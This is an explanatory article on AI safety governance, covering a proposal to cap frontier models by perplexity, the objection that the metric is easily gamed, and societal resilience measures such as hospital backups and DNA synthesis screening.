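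A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, which gives it a reason to speed up again. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", citing Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

An agreement among companies would reduce this pressure. On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure for these limits.

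Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

A model that gave three successive words (or pieces of words) probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the cube root of 64. It was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

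This measure is attractive because it is a single number that people can compute without arguing about what counts as a dangerous ability. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

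Kaplan works for a competitor, but the objection is strong. It also applies to other single measures, because firms that have to meet a target tend to improve the measured number first. A workable limit would probably need several measures, including some that developers can't practise for, as well as outsiders to check the results and some penalty for exceeding the limit. None of the proposals has yet shown that competing companies will keep to a limit when doing so becomes expensive.

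### Preparing for failures that get through

Rules and limits will not stop every failure, and some models run on computers that no developer controls. Societal resilience means preparing institutions to withstand and recover from the harm that still occurs. Bengio and colleagues divide the preparations into four kinds, and a hospital that expects cyberattacks could use all four. It can resist an attack by requiring a second proof of identity at login. It can absorb one by separating its networks, so that a break-in to the billing system doesn't reach intensive care. It can recover by restoring records from offline backups, and adapt by reporting what happened so that others can prepare.

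Preparing for attacks that succeed can be worth more than another improvement to a filter. In an invented example, attackers make 100 attempts a year on a group of hospitals. The hospitals' safeguards stop 95, and each of the other five attacks closes a hospital for ten days, for a total of 50 days. If offline backups let each hospital reopen after one day, the total falls to five days. To achieve the same result by prevention alone, the safeguards would have to stop 99.5 per cent of attacks. Preparation also works whichever AI model the attackers used, including one whose safeguards they have removed.

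The same approach applies to biological weapons. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and governments can watch for outbreaks and stockpile vaccines and antibiotics. These measures would be useful even if nobody used AI to cause harm.

Defences in one place can depend on preparations somewhere else. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital with perfect backups might have to stay closed if an attack also cut off its electricity.

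AI can help with some of this work, for example by finding flaws in software before criminals do. Bengio and colleagues report that Google's Big Sleep agent helped stop an attempt to exploit one such flaw in 2025. But the same ability also helps attackers, so the result depends partly on whether defenders get the tool first and can install fixes quickly.

Few organisations have a strong reason to pay for resilience, because its benefits are spread across society. The UK AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for work on safeguarding societal systems. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. Governments can change the incentives through liability, insurance, subsidies or their own purchases.

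The evidence also needs to improve. Many of the measures come from experience with ordinary disasters and crime, and Bengio and colleagues found little research on how well these measures work against harm involving AI. Some would be easy to test. For example, a hospital can switch off its main records system for an afternoon, with staff ready to switch it back on, and time how long it takes to restore the backup.
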